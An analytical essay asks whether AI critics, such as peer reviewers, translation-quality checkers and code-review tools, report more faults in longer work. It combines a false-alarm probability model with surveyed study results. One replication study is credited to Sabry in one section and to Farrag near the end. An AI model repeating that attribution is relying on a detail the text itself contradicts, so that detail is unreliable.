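# Do AI Critics Find More Faults in More Elaborate Work?

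## What the question means and how to test it

An AI critic is a language model asked to find faults in a piece of work. Critics now read code changes, proofs, research papers and arguments that a system is safe to use, sometimes in bulk. The AAAI-26 conference on artificial intelligence, for example, ran AI reviewers on all 22,977 of its main-track submissions (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026, *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*). A critic usually returns a list of objections, and readers may take a longer list as a sign of worse work.

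Suppose the same critic reviews two reports under the same instructions. One report makes 10 checkable claims, the other makes 100, and all 110 are true. The critic raises no objections to the short report and two to the long one. Both objections are mistaken, but they make the long report look worse. How often this happens with real critics, and whether the shorter report sometimes looks worse instead, depends on several quantities that a simple count of objections doesn't separate.

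### Terms

The artifact is the work under review. Its elaborateness is how much checkable material it contains, which people measure by its length or by the number of steps, claims or supporting documents. These measures usually rise together, but an author can double a paragraph's length without adding a claim.

An objection is one fault that the critic claims to have found, whether or not the fault is real. A false objection criticizes something that is not wrong. *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026) gives an example from a mathematics task in which an AI reviewer rejected the correct answer, 17, arguing that the true count had to be smaller. The model that had written the solution changed the answer to 7 in response.

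A nitpick is a criticism that is true but too small to matter for the decision at hand. Kim and colleagues had scientists rate correctness and significance separately, judging significance only for criticisms they had already found correct.

Some critics must accept or reject the artifact, and "verifier" is then the better name. A verifier makes a false rejection when it judges a sound artifact faulty, and a false acceptance when it judges a faulty artifact sound. (Papers disagree about which of these to call a "false positive". Mahmud (2026), in *RTLReviewBench*, a test of AI reviewers on hardware design code, treats "buggy" as the positive class, while Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, treat "correct" as positive, so the same mistake gets opposite names.)

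Verdicts and objections should be scored separately, because either can be right when the other is wrong. Mahmud found that 12 models rejected between 2% and 59% of correct modules, and that some correct verdicts rested on wrong reasons. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, flagged 74% of the buggy modules but correctly explained the fault in only 41%. Jin and Chen list "performance nitpick" among the reasons models give for rejecting correct code, meaning that the model treats efficiency as a requirement when nobody asked for it. Its remark about speed may well be true even though it was wrong to reject the code.

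### The basic model

Let an artifact contain n checkable claims, of which a share p is faulty. The critic objects to each faulty claim with probability s (the catch rate) and to each sound claim with probability f (the false-alarm rate). The faulty claims contribute nps objections on average and the sound ones n(1 − p)f, so

expected objections = n[ps + (1 − p)f].

If, for illustration, p = 2%, s = 60% and f = 1%, an artifact of 10 claims receives 0.22 objections on average. One of 100 claims receives 2.18, of which 1.2 are real and 0.98 are false. Real and false objections both increase in proportion to the number of claims, so the false share is 45% at both lengths. If p stays constant and the false share still rises with length, then s or f must have changed.

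For a sound artifact, p is zero, the expected count is nf, and the chance of drawing no objections is (1 − f)^n. With f = 1%, that chance is 90% for an artifact of 10 claims but only 37% for one of 100 claims. With f = 0.1%, it is 90% for the 100-claim artifact. So if a critic's false-alarm rate is a tenth as high, sound work can be about ten times as long and have the same chance of drawing no objections. Statisticians call this the multiple comparisons problem. MathWorld's *Multiple Comparisons Problem* gives 1 − (1 − α)^m as the chance of at least one false rejection in m independent tests, each with error rate α. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) applies the same formula to AI proof checking, with the steps of a proof as the claims.

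The escape formula assumes that false alarms on different claims are independent. The expected number of false alarms is the same with or without independence, because averages add either way. The chance of at least one false alarm does depend on it, and *Multiple Testing, Multiple Comparisons* (2024) gives the limits of that chance as α and mα. For 100 sound claims and f = 1%, the chance is 63% under independence but could be anywhere from 1% to 100%. At 1%, the false alarms all occur together, so 99 artifacts in 100 draw no objections and the other draws 100. At 100%, every artifact draws exactly one. The average is one objection per artifact in all three cases, but a verifier that rejects on any objection would reject 1%, 63% or 100% of the artifacts.

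Real critics' false objections are probably clumped, since many come from a persistent misconception. Mahmud traced false rejections to recurring causes, such as misapplied rules of the hardware language and requirements that were not in the specification. Mahmud also collected five verdicts per module from each of three models, and 93–94% of modules got five identical verdicts, so running the same critic again mostly reproduces its mistakes. That result concerns repeated verdicts on one module, not different claims within one artifact, but it suggests how clumps arise. If a critic misreads some construct, the resulting false objections will tend to concentrate in artifacts that use the construct often.

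Using a single f for all claims is also a simplification. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), a panel judged objections that AI systems had raised to real scientific papers. Among the frontier systems' objections to mathematics, the panel found 30% false on astrophysics papers and 67% false on machine-learning papers, compared with 3% for objections about general issues. These are shares of objections, and converting them to rates per claim would require knowing how many sound claims the critics had passed over. But they make it likely that adding twenty pages of derivations carries a very different risk from adding twenty pages of discussion.

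### Why the count might rise, or fall

AI critics may find more faults in longer work simply because it contains more. *Lost in Stories* (2026) found that contradictions in AI-written stories increase linearly with length. If that is the only reason the count rises, the longer list of faults is accurate. Whether the longer work is worse depends on its use. One bad step can invalidate a proof, but a report with 98 true claims and two false ones may be more useful than a report with 10 true ones.

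Alternatively, the critic's error rate per claim stays the same, but more elaborate work gives it more claims to misjudge, as with the two sound reports. The extra objections are then all false.

The false-alarm rate might also rise with length. A critic that loses track of a definition given twenty pages earlier may report that the definition is missing. Kim and colleagues attribute most of the incorrect AI criticisms in their study to three weaknesses, including losing track of content across long papers and supplementary files. *When Auditors Fabricate* (2026) describes an extreme case, in which Gemini 3.0 Pro received a large batch of documents with planted absurdities and reported others that appeared in none of them, including a "telepathic squirrel". *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026) provides weaker evidence. An AI judge's errors correlated with the length of the text it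 judged, but the correlation was small (r = 0.173) and the errors included missed faults as well as false alarms.

Finally, the critic may examine larger artifacts more thoroughly. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* describes a product designed to give large or complex code changes more agents and a deeper read. More passes should raise the catch rate and can also raise the false-alarm rate. In Anthropic's internal use, changes of over 1,000 lines averaged 7.5 findings and changes of under 50 lines averaged 0.5. The larger changes had fifteen times as many findings but fewer per line, with less than 0.75 per 100 lines compared with more than one for the smaller changes.

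Length can instead lower the number of faults reported, and one reason is that critics may catch a smaller share of the errors in longer material. *When Auditors Fabricate* reports that the model recovered 50% of planted errors from single documents, 60% from small batches and 2.8% from large ones. *Development of Automated Software Design Document Review Methods Using Large Language Models* (2025) found that detection dropped markedly once documents passed 5,000 characters, though it used GPT models that are now several generations old. *Same evaluation, more tokens* (2025) observed that AI translation evaluators write much less about a long text than about the same text split into pieces, too little to list every error.

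Length could also improve the model's overall opinion of the work. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), AI judges compared summaries of the same article and preferred the longer one in about 74% of decided pairs. The longer summaries may just have been better, though. *Judging the Judges* (2026) controlled for this by padding answers without improving them. Three of the five judges still favored the padded version, while Claude slightly favored the unpadded one. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found almost no such bias in 21 judges on a standard set of chat questions, but warned against generalizing from that one setting. All of these judges chose between answers, so the results don't show whether the same preference makes a critic list fewer faults.

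We cannot distinguish these possibilities by counting objections alone. In every row of the table below, the critic raises an average of 0.5 objections to a 10-claim report and 5 to a 100-claim report. The numbers are invented, and f is zero unless the row gives a value.

| What is going on | 10-claim report | 100-claim report | False objections to the long report |
|---|---|---|---|
| More real faults | 1 fault, s = 50% | 10 faults, s = 50% | 0 |
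| More chances for false alarms | no faults, f = 5% | no faults, f = 5% | 5 |
| A rising false-alarm rate | 1 fault, s = 50% | 1 fault, s = 50%, f ≈ 4.5% | 4.5 |
| More effort on larger work | 1 fault, s = 50% | 5 faults, s = 100% | 0 |
| A falling catch rate | 1 fault, s = 50% | 20 faults, s = 25% | 0 |

Published counts have the same ambiguity. In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) ran a GPT-5 checker over papers from the NeurIPS machine-learning conference and found that detected mistakes per paper rose from 3.8 in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025. The papers might have become sloppier, or they might have had longer appendices. The count still rose when the researchers repeated the analysis on only the first 10 pages of each paper, so longer appendices can't explain the whole increase. But those pages might also have contained more claims, or the checker might have raised more false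 objections.

### Designs that can separate the explanations

The most direct test gives the critic sound work of varied length, so that every objection is false. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) did this for automatic translation scoring in *Penalizing Length*. They define length bias as the gap between the average score at a given length and the true quality, so an unbiased scorer's average stays the same across lengths when quality is constant. They took professionally corrected translations and joined consecutive segments into passages of one to five segments. All six scoring systems gave the longer passages lower scores. False alarms accumulate in longer passages even at a constant rate, so to tell whether the rate itself rises with length, an experimenter has to check whether scores fall more steeply than accumulation alone would produce. Zhang and colleagues argue that they do.

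This design depends on the work labelled sound actually being sound. Sabry (2026) replicated Jin and Chen's experiment in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* and discovered that the released verification code never called one benchmark's test assertions. When models had to explain and fix the code, they rejected 20.3% of the programs labelled correct under the original scoring, but only 5.9% under corrected labels. Bad labels do more harm in long artifacts. If one segment in 200 contains an unnoticed fault, 95% of the 10-segment artifacts labelled sound really are sound, compared with 61% of the 100-segment ones. A critic that finds these faults will appear to raise more false alarms as length increases.

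Another approach holds the content fixed and changes the wording. Zhang and colleagues had a model rephrase translations, and kept 1,759 pairs of a shorter and a longer version that two professional annotators both judged equal in quality. The purpose-trained scorers tended to favour the shorter version, while Gemini-2.5-Flash favoured the longer. This method isolates the effect of verbosity, but it is a weak test of elaborateness in the fuller sense because the number of claims stays the same.

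To measure the catch rate, an experimenter plants known errors in an artifact and counts how many the critic reports. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into AI-written code, partly because people find it hard to grade a free-form critique without a known fault to compare it against. To test the effect of length, the experimenter should plant the same errors in artifacts of several sizes. Planted errors can, however, be easier to catch than natural ones. On the same 42 hardware designs, the 12 models in Mahmud's study missed 28 of 504 real bugs but only 9 of 504 artificial ones. A catch rate alone also leaves f unknown. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in 10 psychology papers, and the best system caught 71. Litvak did not measure false objections, so a system that objected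 to every sentence could have scored higher.

*Auditing AI peer reviewers* addresses that gap by also running the critics on clean copies of the papers and having its panel judge the objections. It also shows why studies need to report both counts and shares. With a more structured prompt, GPT-5.5's false objections to machine-learning papers fell from 12 to 9, but its total objections fell from 131 to 69, so the false share rose from 9% to 13%.

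The only way to count nitpicks is to have people check each objection, which takes a lot of time. Kim and colleagues needed 45 scientists and 469 hours to rate 2,960 criticisms, or about nine and a half minutes each. Length also affects human judgment. *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (2026) found that participants adopted a wrong AI answer least often when it was of medium length. If critics write longer objections to longer artifacts, the accuracy of the human checks could change with artifact length, along with the nitpicking they are supposed to measure.

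These designs account for effort only if the experimenter also controls it, either by fixing the number of agents, the reading budget and the instructions, or by varying them while the artifact stays the same. Limits on output matter just as much. Kim and colleagues told their AI reviewers to raise at most five criticisms per paper, and the reviewers averaged 4.2, so their counts could barely rise for longer papers.

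## Translation checkers and text length

Researchers can lengthen a translation without changing its quality by adding the next sentences of the same document. Translation also has an established scheme for counting faults, called Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM). An annotator highlights each faulty stretch of text, known as an error span, and labels it minor or major. A minor error usually adds one penalty point and a major error five, and the translation's score is the total.

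Some automatic checkers predict a score directly. Others list the error spans, and software then adds up the penalties. Juraska, Domhan and colleagues (2025), in *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval*, built one of each from the same base model. A general-purpose language model can also be prompted to list error spans. *The Devil is in the Errors* (2023) introduced this technique as AutoMQM. Quality estimation is the task of checking a translation against its source text without a human translation for comparison.

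### Adding correct text

Zhang and colleagues tested six checkers on growing passages of corrected translations. Two were trained scorers, and four were models that list errors. The translations were from English into ten languages, and the editors who corrected them had often rewritten them completely. Each segment was one or two sentences long. The researchers left out documents whose first five segments exceeded 500 tokens (words or parts of words).

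Every checker's average score dropped in all ten languages. The table gives the range of these drops on a 100-point scale, and its last column comes from a separate test with pairs of equally good translations.

| Checker | Type | Points lost from one segment to five | Preference for the shorter of two equal translations (from English / into English) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetricX-24 QE | trained scorer | 4.0–8.0 | 56.4% / 51.9% |
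| CometKiwi | trained scorer | 1.5–5.6 | 50.4% / 60.4% |
| xCOMET-XL | trained scorer | not tested | 52.4% / 53.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | prompted to list errors | 2.5–9.3 | 50.5% / 51.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | prompted to list errors | 5.4–13.5 | 49.9% / 48.9% |
| Gemini 2.0 | fine-tuned to list errors | 1.7–5.3 | not tested |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | prompted to list errors | 1.8–8.6 | not tested |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | prompted to list errors | not tested | 40.6% / 42.2% |

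A minor error lowers the score by four points on this scale, so Qwen3-8B's loss is equivalent to between 1.4 and 3.4 false minor errors in the four added segments. Zhang and colleagues consider this loss too large to come from accumulation alone. But a checker with the same false-alarm rate at every length would lose just as much if it wrongly marked a minor error in roughly a third to five-sixths of segments. If the rate rose with length, the fifth segment would lower the score more than the second, but the total loss doesn't show whether this happened.

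Some of the marked errors may also be real. In *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, Almaghout, Federmann and Gao (2026) measured human annotators' agreement that a segment contains no errors, on a scale from 0 to 1. It was 0.10 on one public dataset and 0.47 on another. They think the low figures come from long, nearly perfect passages, where annotators disagree about whether a subtle imperfection counts as an error. If the "error-free" translations in the audit had one minor flaw per five segments, a perfect checker's scores would fall by 3.2 points as the text grew from one segment to five. That would explain much of the fine-tuned Gemini's loss but less than half of Qwen3-8B's in the worst languages.

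### Choosing between translations of the same text

Zhang and colleagues' test with equally good paraphrases used 844 pairs translated from English and 915 translated into English. With samples of that size, a result within about three points of 50% could be chance. Among the trained scorers, only MetricX in one direction and CometKiwi in the other clearly preferred shorter text. Llama and Qwen look neutral, but they produced readable output for both translations in only 731 and 940 pairs, and they failed more often on longer text. Gemini 2.5 Flash clearly preferred the longer version in both directions, so padding a sentence can raise or lower its score depending on the checker.

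These preferences matter when developers generate many translations and let a checker pick one. Mrozinski, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Quality Estimation Reranking for Document-Level Translation*, found that picking the best of 32 candidates improved a standard quality score by 5.09 points overall, using their best trained scorer, but by only 2.34 points on documents of 512 to 1,024 tokens. (Some of the decline probably comes from the tools, since several of them can't read past 512 tokens.)

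They also had a Gemma 3 model either give each candidate translation a single overall score or list its errors. Choosing by overall score generally gave better translations. One problem with the lists was that a nonsensical translation might get just one major error, while a flawed but comprehensible one had several separate errors to list. Counting errors then favors the worse translation, because there is less in it to check.

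### Reading a whole document at once

In *Same evaluation, more tokens*, Domhan and Zhu kept the text the same and varied how much of it the checker read at once. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o machine translations that human annotators had already marked up. The models read them as separate segments (103 tokens on average, counting source and translation), as whole documents (507 tokens) or in groups of five documents (2,713 tokens).

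The more text the models read at once, the fewer errors they marked in total. Haiku and GPT-4o also agreed less often with the human annotators about which of two translation systems was better. This drop in agreement suggests that the models were missing real errors, not just making fewer false objections.

The paper's main remedy for off-the-shelf models is focus sentence prompting, which shows the model the full source and translation but asks it to check one sentence at a time. This kept the number of marks and the ranking accuracy much steadier across text lengths, and on long texts the marks overlapped more with those of human annotators. The method takes more computation because every sentence needs its own query containing the whole document, although caching the repeated text reduces this.

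The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-4o on 43,307 human-annotated examples of all three lengths. It could then check a long text in one pass with a steady error count and high ranking accuracy. Only English–German appeared in both the training and test data, but the fine-tuned model became more consistent across lengths on the other language pairs too. At the two shorter lengths, it marked fewer errors than the other methods and still ranked systems well, so many of the extra errors they marked probably did little to help distinguish good translations from bad ones. Without fine-tuning, showing the model five examples of about the right length barely helped.

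Sentence-by-sentence checking can miss a sentence the translator skipped, because there is nothing in the translation to check. *Extending Automatic Machine Translation Evaluation to Book-Length Documents* (2025) describes a workaround that matches sentences in the source and the translation and reports the share left unmatched.

Inconsistency between sentences is harder to handle. In *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation*, Kim, Zouhar and colleagues (2026) assembled Korean documents from segments translated by different systems. Readers who were asked which of two passages came from a single translator chose correctly 87.3% of the time. But professional annotators who scored the documents segment by segment, with the full text in view, marked about as many errors in the assembled documents as in the coherent ones. Focus sentence prompting has a similar format, so I expect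 it to miss some of the same problems.

### How both results can be true

Zhang and colleagues found that longer text loses more points, while Domhan and Zhu found that models mark fewer errors in longer inputs. Both can be true because the first result compares long texts with short ones, while the second compares checking the same text whole and in parts. Suppose a checker marks one error in a single segment and 2.5 errors when it reads five similar segments together. The longer text looks worse because it has more marked errors, but the checker has still marked half as many as the five it would have marked by reading the segments separately.

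Domhan and Zhu's own data fit this pattern. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's replies averaged about 300 tokens for a whole English–German document, compared with about 1,000 tokens in total when it checked the same document in segments. The documents had 5.8 segments on average, so one segment drew a reply of about 170 tokens. Nearly six times as much text therefore produced a reply less than twice as long. (Reply length is only a rough proxy for the number of errors marked.)

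Whether a checker gives a score or lists errors doesn't explain much. Four of the checkers in the audit listed errors, and they penalized added text just as the trained scorers did. Domhan and Zhu also asked for an overall score along with the list, and ranking accuracy still fell on long texts unless they also used focus sentence prompting.

Alternatively, the model may spread its attention over too much text. But a long input can't be the whole problem, because focus sentence prompting leaves the whole document in the input and still recovers the missing marks. Domhan and Zhu suspect that models are unused to writing long replies. In a large sample of ordinary chats, 99% of replies were under 516 tokens, about half of what a full error list for a document would need. Their experiment can't fully separate the two explanations, because asking about one sentence both shortens the reply and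 directs the model's attention.

Whatever the cause, newer models may skip less of a long text. In *What Does LLM Refinement Actually Improve?*, Tan, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had models revise translations either all at once or segment by segment, with the full document in view both times. In the first round, GPT-4o changed 17.7% of the text when working by segment but only 1.2% when revising the whole document. For GPT-5.2, the figures were 27.8% and 25.8%. Revising is a different task from listing errors, but these results make me reluctant to assume that current models skip as much as the 2024 models did.

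Training data best explains why MetricX predicts more errors in longer text. Long passages in that data were rarely perfect, so the model learned to associate length with errors. This association is reasonable for ordinary machine translation. If 80% of segments are clean, only about a third of five-segment passages will be completely clean. But it misleads on passages that researchers chose because they were clean.

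Zhang and colleagues tested this by training a version to predict errors per unit of length, then multiplying the prediction by the length. This reduced the penalty beyond three segments, and accuracy on standard tests stayed within 1.5 points of the original. They also report that larger versions of MetricX were no less biased, but they ran that comparison on the paraphrase pairs, so it is weak evidence about the penalty for added text.

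When they planted a major error in the first segment, adding clean segments changed MetricX's score less than it had without the error. If MetricX were just adding up false alarms, the clean segments should have changed the score by the same amount in both cases. The fine-tuned Gemini showed no consistent difference of this kind, which is closer to what simple addition would predict. So I think the penalty from models that list errors comes mostly from accumulated false or trivial marks.

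Dividing by length is a simple way to remove that accumulation. Tan and colleagues combined focus sentence prompting with a score based on errors per 1,000 tokens. If the false-alarm rate is constant, this score won't fall on average as clean text gets longer. But a critical error that lowers the score by five points in a 1,000-token document lowers it by only one point in a 5,000-token document. This dilution is reasonable when judging the average quality of a translation, but not when judging a proof, where one wrong step can invalidate the whole argument.

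### What carries over to reasoning and code

False alarms should accumulate in any other setting where people add up objections. I also expect a critic that must cover a large piece of work in one reply to leave things out, but these experiments used texts averaging under 3,000 tokens, and many code changes and papers are far longer. Any grader trained on human fault labels could pick up the same bias if its training data has few long examples without faults, which seems likely for code as well.

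The error rates themselves probably won't transfer to proofs and programs. A checker can compare most translated sentences with the source one at a time, and a mistake in one sentence rarely makes the next one wrong. In proofs and programs, later parts depend on earlier ones, so a critic that examines the parts separately has to know what the earlier parts established. But running a program can settle many objections to code, while even professional translators often disagree about whether a slightly awkward phrase is an error.

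## AI code review of large and small changes

Developers usually add code to a shared project through a pull request, a set of edits that colleagues review before it joins the main version. Some pull requests change one line and others change thousands, and AI reviewers now comment on both. Real faults should be easier to tell from false ones in code than in translation, because anyone can run a program and see what it does. But most figures from everyday use are counts of comments that nobody checked by running the code.

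### Findings per change and per line

In March 2026, Anthropic published averages for its Code Review product from months of use on nearly all of the company's own pull requests. The first two rows of this table are the published figures, and the last two follow from them by division.

| | Changes under 50 lines | Changes over 1,000 lines |
|---|---|---|
| Share with at least one finding | 31% | 84% |
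| Average findings per change | 0.5 | 7.5 |
| Average among changes with findings | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Findings per 100 changed lines | more than 1 | less than 0.75 |

The average of 0.5 must include changes without findings, since every other change has at least one. The last row gives only limits, and the real gap could be much wider. If the small changes averaged 20 lines and the large ones 2,000, the densities would be 2.5 and 0.375 findings per 100 lines. (So these averages give authors no reason to expect fewer findings in total from splitting up a large change.)

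The density could fall because the reviewer misses more in large changes, or because large changes often contain generated files or moved code, which leave little to criticize. The product also merges duplicate findings, so a mistake repeated in 20 places might count once.

Small changes have a lot of old code around them. In one of Anthropic's examples, a customer's change touched code next to an existing bug that was silently wiping an encryption key cache, and the reviewer reported that bug. If the reviewer checks the surrounding code as well as the edit, the number of changed lines understates how much it checks, especially for small changes.

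The findings also cluster in certain changes. If findings were independent and every large change had the same expected number, 7.5, fewer than one large change in 1,000 would have none, but 16% had none. Under the same assumptions, 61% of small changes would have no findings, and 69% had none. Some changes of over 1,000 lines probably contain little that needs checking, so line count is a rough measure of how elaborate code is.

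Larger changes get more reviewing agents, so the two columns differ in reviewers as well as in code. According to Anthropic's documentation, each agent looks for a different class of problem, and a verification step then checks the candidates against how the code behaves. A related command for reviewing code locally has an effort setting, which at its lowest level reports only the highest-confidence findings and at higher levels covers more. Users can also raise or remove the command's default limit on the number of findings. Two teams using different settings could therefore get lists of quite different lengths for the same code.

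### What "less than 1% marked incorrect" can show

Anthropic also reported that engineers marked less than 1% of findings as incorrect. If that were the true error rate for both large and small changes, the reviewer would make fewer than one false objection per 13 large changes and fewer than one per 200 small ones. Nearly all of the extra findings on large changes would then be real.

But this statistic includes a false finding only if an engineer notices the error and reports it. An engineer might accept a plausible explanation without checking it. If engineers marked only one in ten false findings, the true share could be close to 10%. The figure also isn't broken down by the size of the change. If half of all findings came from large changes, almost 2% of those could be false, with no false findings on small changes.

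The figure doesn't measure nitpicking either, because a trivial finding can be correct. The product's current feedback button groups nitpicks with false findings, because Anthropic tells developers in its documentation to click thumbs-down when a finding is "wrong or noisy".

Still, this figure is hard to reconcile with a reviewer whose findings are mostly false. If even half were false, engineers would have had to leave at least 98% of the false ones unmarked, which seems unlikely when they were reviewing comments on code they know well.

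### False objections in a benchmark of real changes

*SWR-Bench* (Zeng, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reported a far worse result. It tested AI reviewers on 1,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects. Half contained at least one issue that had come up in human review and led to a fix, and half contained none. The best combination in the main comparison, a tool called PR-Review running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, found 23.2% of the known issues, and 16.7% of its comments matched one. The harmonic mean of these two rates, known as F1, was 19.4%. GPT-5 reached an F1 of 20.9% with the same tool, and combining five reviews by Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 23.8%.

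On this scoring, about five comments in six were false. But the benchmark counts a comment as false unless it matches an issue a person had already raised, so a tool would lose points for finding a real bug that people had overlooked. The researchers tried to remove pull requests with faults that developers fixed later, though an automatic search for such faults can miss some. The benchmark therefore probably overstates false objections, while Anthropic's method probably understates them because it counts a finding as right unless someone complains.

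The published rates also make it possible to work out how many comments PR-Review made on changes with different numbers of known issues:

| Known issues in the change | Number of changes | Comments per change | Share of known issues found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 1.3 | – |
| 1 | 266 | 1.3 | 38% |
| 2 | 139 | 1.4 | 24% |
| 3 | 56 | 1.4 | 16% |
| 4 | 17 | 1.6 | 12% |
| 5 or more (7.7 on average) | 22 | 1.5 | 9% |

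PR-Review commented about as often on clean changes as on faulty ones, and hardly more on changes with many faults, so the number of comments would have been almost useless for deciding which changes needed work. The researchers matched clean and faulty changes by size so that models couldn't use size to guess which were faulty. The table doesn't show how size varied among the faulty changes, although those with more issues were probably larger.

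PR-Review writes its whole review in one reply. The translation checkers left out many errors when they too had to cover a long text in one reply. Anthropic's product uses several agents and assigns more of them to larger changes, and its average number of findings rose fifteenfold. How a tool divides up the work may therefore strongly affect whether its list of findings grows with the size of the change.

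Zeng and colleagues also tested the effect of effort directly. They ran the same reviewer several times on the same code and had a model merge the reviews. With ten runs of Gemini 2.5 Flash, the share of known issues found rose from 13.9% to 30.4%, while precision (the share of comments that matched a known issue) stayed at about 17%. Matched issues rose from about 130 to 290, and unmatched comments from about 650 to 1,400. Since the code was the same, the increase came entirely from more reviewing. A verification step like Anthropic's may remove many of the false objections that extra reviewing adds, but Anthropic's published figures don't include a comparison of results with and without it.

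To find out why PR-Review made mistakes, the researchers read 100 of its false objections about how code behaves:

- 48% ignored relevant context. One comment warned that unpacking a variable could cause an error, although the same commit had constructed the variable in a way that made this safe.
- 17% treated a large modification as a risk in itself.
- 16% were vague, such as advice to verify new logic without naming a flaw.
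- 13% came from not knowing the conventions of the project or field.
- The remaining 6% had rarer causes.

The 17% figure is the most direct sign in these data that size itself can lead to false objections. We can't work out from it how much the effect grows with size, because the researchers didn't report how large the affected changes were or how many large changes passed without such a comment. Missing context could become more or less of a problem as changes grow, because the reviewer sees more of the relevant code but also has to connect parts that are further apart.

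### Comments that developers ignore

Developers' reactions provide another rough check. In *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?*, Sun, Kuang and colleagues (2025) studied 16 AI review tools on GitHub, a site where developers host and review code. They had enough data on four of the tools to trace whether comments led to edits. Human reviewers' comments did so 60% of the time, compared with 0.9% to 19.2% for the AI tools. The comments counted include praise, summaries and general advice. Among comments with a specific suggestion and a clear outcome, about 79% of the human ones led to edits, compared with 1% to 26% for the AI tools.

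A developer may agree with a comment but decide that the fix isn't worth the trouble, so an ignored comment isn't necessarily false. The tools also used models from the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 families, which are now very old. Even within this sample, 12.6% of the specific suggestions from GPT-4 models led to edits, compared with 5.4% for GPT-3.5 models.

A comment count can rise without any judgment about the code. ChatGPT-CodeReview, the most widely used tool in the study, goes through a change file by file and comments on each file it reviews, so a change to 20 files would get about 20 comments even if all the files were fine. It had posted 19,549 comments on 2,238 pull requests, an average of 8.7 each. In the sample the researchers examined closely, 40% of its comments contained no specific suggestion.

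Sun and colleagues also trained a statistical model to predict which AI comments would lead to edits. Comments on code with more added lines were more likely to lead to edits, while the number of lines deleted across the whole commit didn't shift the predictions in a consistent direction. This is weak evidence against the idea that comments get worse as the code under review grows. But it's only an association, and longer additions may simply contain more that needs fixing.

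*From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues, 2026) examined 98 pull requests that AI agents had written, only bots had reviewed, and developers had closed without merging. In 60.2% of these, at most 30% of the comments concerned crashes, security, architecture or other problems that the researchers considered important. The number of comments was a poor guide to their quality. Reviews in which nearly all comments were important usually had one to three comments, while those with almost no important comments had anywhere from one to eight.

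The researchers identified important comments by keywords, so a false warning about a crash counts as signal and a correct remark about style counts as noise. This makes the result closer to a measure of nitpicking than of false objections. They also selected only pull requests that had failed, so we can't tell whether noisy reviews caused the failures.

Reviewers sometimes comment on code outside the change under review, and a larger repository contains more such code. Farrag (2026), in *Reviewing Beyond the Change*, analyzed 92,042 comments on pull requests by AI agents and found that 6.5% named an existing file, function or other item outside the change. The odds of such a reference rose by 35% for each tenfold increase in the number of code files in the repository, which would raise a 6.5% share to about 8.6%.

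Farrag's study can't show that AI reviewers object more to large changes. It excluded bot accounts, so people posted the comments, though some may have pasted in text from an AI tool. It also varied the size of the repository rather than the size of the change, and measured the share of comments rather than their number. The study does suggest that good review depends more on outside code in larger repositories, where missing context could therefore cause false objections more often.

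### Correct code and more elaborate instructions

Field studies rarely establish whether a comment was right. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, by Jin and Chen, tested five models on pairs of short Python programs, one labelled correct and one containing a known bug. The models judged whether each program met a written requirement, under three sets of instructions. The first asked only for a yes or no, the second also asked for an explanation, and the third asked for an explanation and corrected code if the answer was no. The table shows the results on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems.

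| Model | False rejections: verdict only | With explanation | With explanation and fix | False acceptances: verdict only → explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2% | 58.5% | 73.2% | 2.4% → 0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6% | 23.2% | 34.1% | 8.5% → 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2% | 34.1% | 36.0% | 2.4% → 0.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3% | 86.6% | 84.1% | 17.1% → 6.1% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 35.9% | 31.1% | 48.8% | 6.7% → 4.9% |

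GPT-4o rejected 43 of the supposedly correct programs when it gave only a verdict and 120 when it also had to explain and fix. But it also rejected the four buggy programs it had previously accepted. The other models' results changed less, and two of them wrongly rejected fewer programs when they had to explain but not fix. All five models rejected more correct programs under the longest instructions than under the shortest.

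This experiment shows that asking a critic for more output can make it harsher. It doesn't show that critics reject longer code more often, because the programs were identical in all three conditions. One possible reason for the harshness is that a request for a fix suggests there is something to fix. Another is that the instructions put the yes or no before the explanation, so unless the model reasoned privately first, the explanation came too late to correct the verdict. In tests on hardware code, Mahmud found that reasoning before the verdict sharply reduced false rejections by weaker models, and that the position of the reasoning mattered more than the instruction to reason.

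Jin and Chen sorted the reasons given in 4,190 false rejections. Almost half (48.2%) were claims that the program's logic was wrong, often without giving an input on which it would fail. Another 14.1% added a requirement that wasn't in the task, 13.2% alleged a mistake at a boundary, such as using "less than" where the code needed "less than or equal to", and 11.7% misread the task. Complaints about style or speed were rare. Most of these objections, if true, would have been good reasons to reject the code.

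Some of the reported faults were real. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, a replication also by Farrag, found the faulty labels in this experiment. In November 2026, Farrag gave the programs, along with Java versions of some of them, to six newer models. Most were low-cost models, such as Claude Haiku 5.5 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. On programs that had passed a stricter check, the average false rejection rate rose from 10.6% when the models gave only a verdict to 16.0% when they also gave an explanation and fix. The models still varied widely. GLM 5.3 Flash went from 1.9% to 5.2%, and GPT-6 Luna from 24.8% to 27.4%. After Farrag removed more programs that turned out to be defective and restored some that the check had wrongly excluded, the averages were 3.7% and 5.9%.

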